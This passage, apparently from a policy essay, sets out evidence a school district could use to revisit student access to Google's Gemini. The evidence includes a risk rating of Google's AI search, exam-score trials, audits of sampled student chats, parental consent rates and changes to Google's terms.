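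The same applies to Google Search if the district turns it on with AI answers. Common Sense Media based its poor rating of those features on more than 2,600 test interactions, according to PBS's *Google's AI search features pose 'unacceptable risk' to children, new report finds* (2026), so a district would need strong evidence of its own to disregard the rating.

Evidence about learning will take longer to gather. If scores on supervised exams fall most in the schools that use Gemini most, the district should run a randomised trial. If the trial shows a loss in learning, the district should limit Gemini to supervised lessons or to staff.

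For an earlier warning, the district could tell families, then remove students' names from a random sample of 500 chats and have teachers count how many include requests for finished work. The result would be accurate to within about four percentage points. If students ask for complete essays or answers in half the chats, they are using Gemini much as students in the Turkish trial used the plain chatbot, and homework access should end.

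Low parental consent or low student use would be a practical reason to change access. If so few parents opt in that most teachers give up on Gemini, the district could keep it for staff and let teachers project it in class. If only one student in 20 opens Gemini in a typical month, the district is vetting a product and collecting forms for very little benefit.

The district should also reconsider its decision if Google changes its terms, especially if the company asks to train its models on student chats or makes another service conditional on accepting AI. The district should keep a tested alternative ready, because without one, threatening to leave would give it little leverage.

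Good results should count as well. If the high schools that got Gemini back first did better on exams taken without it, the district would have a reason to pay for training more teachers and phoning the parents who hadn't returned their forms.
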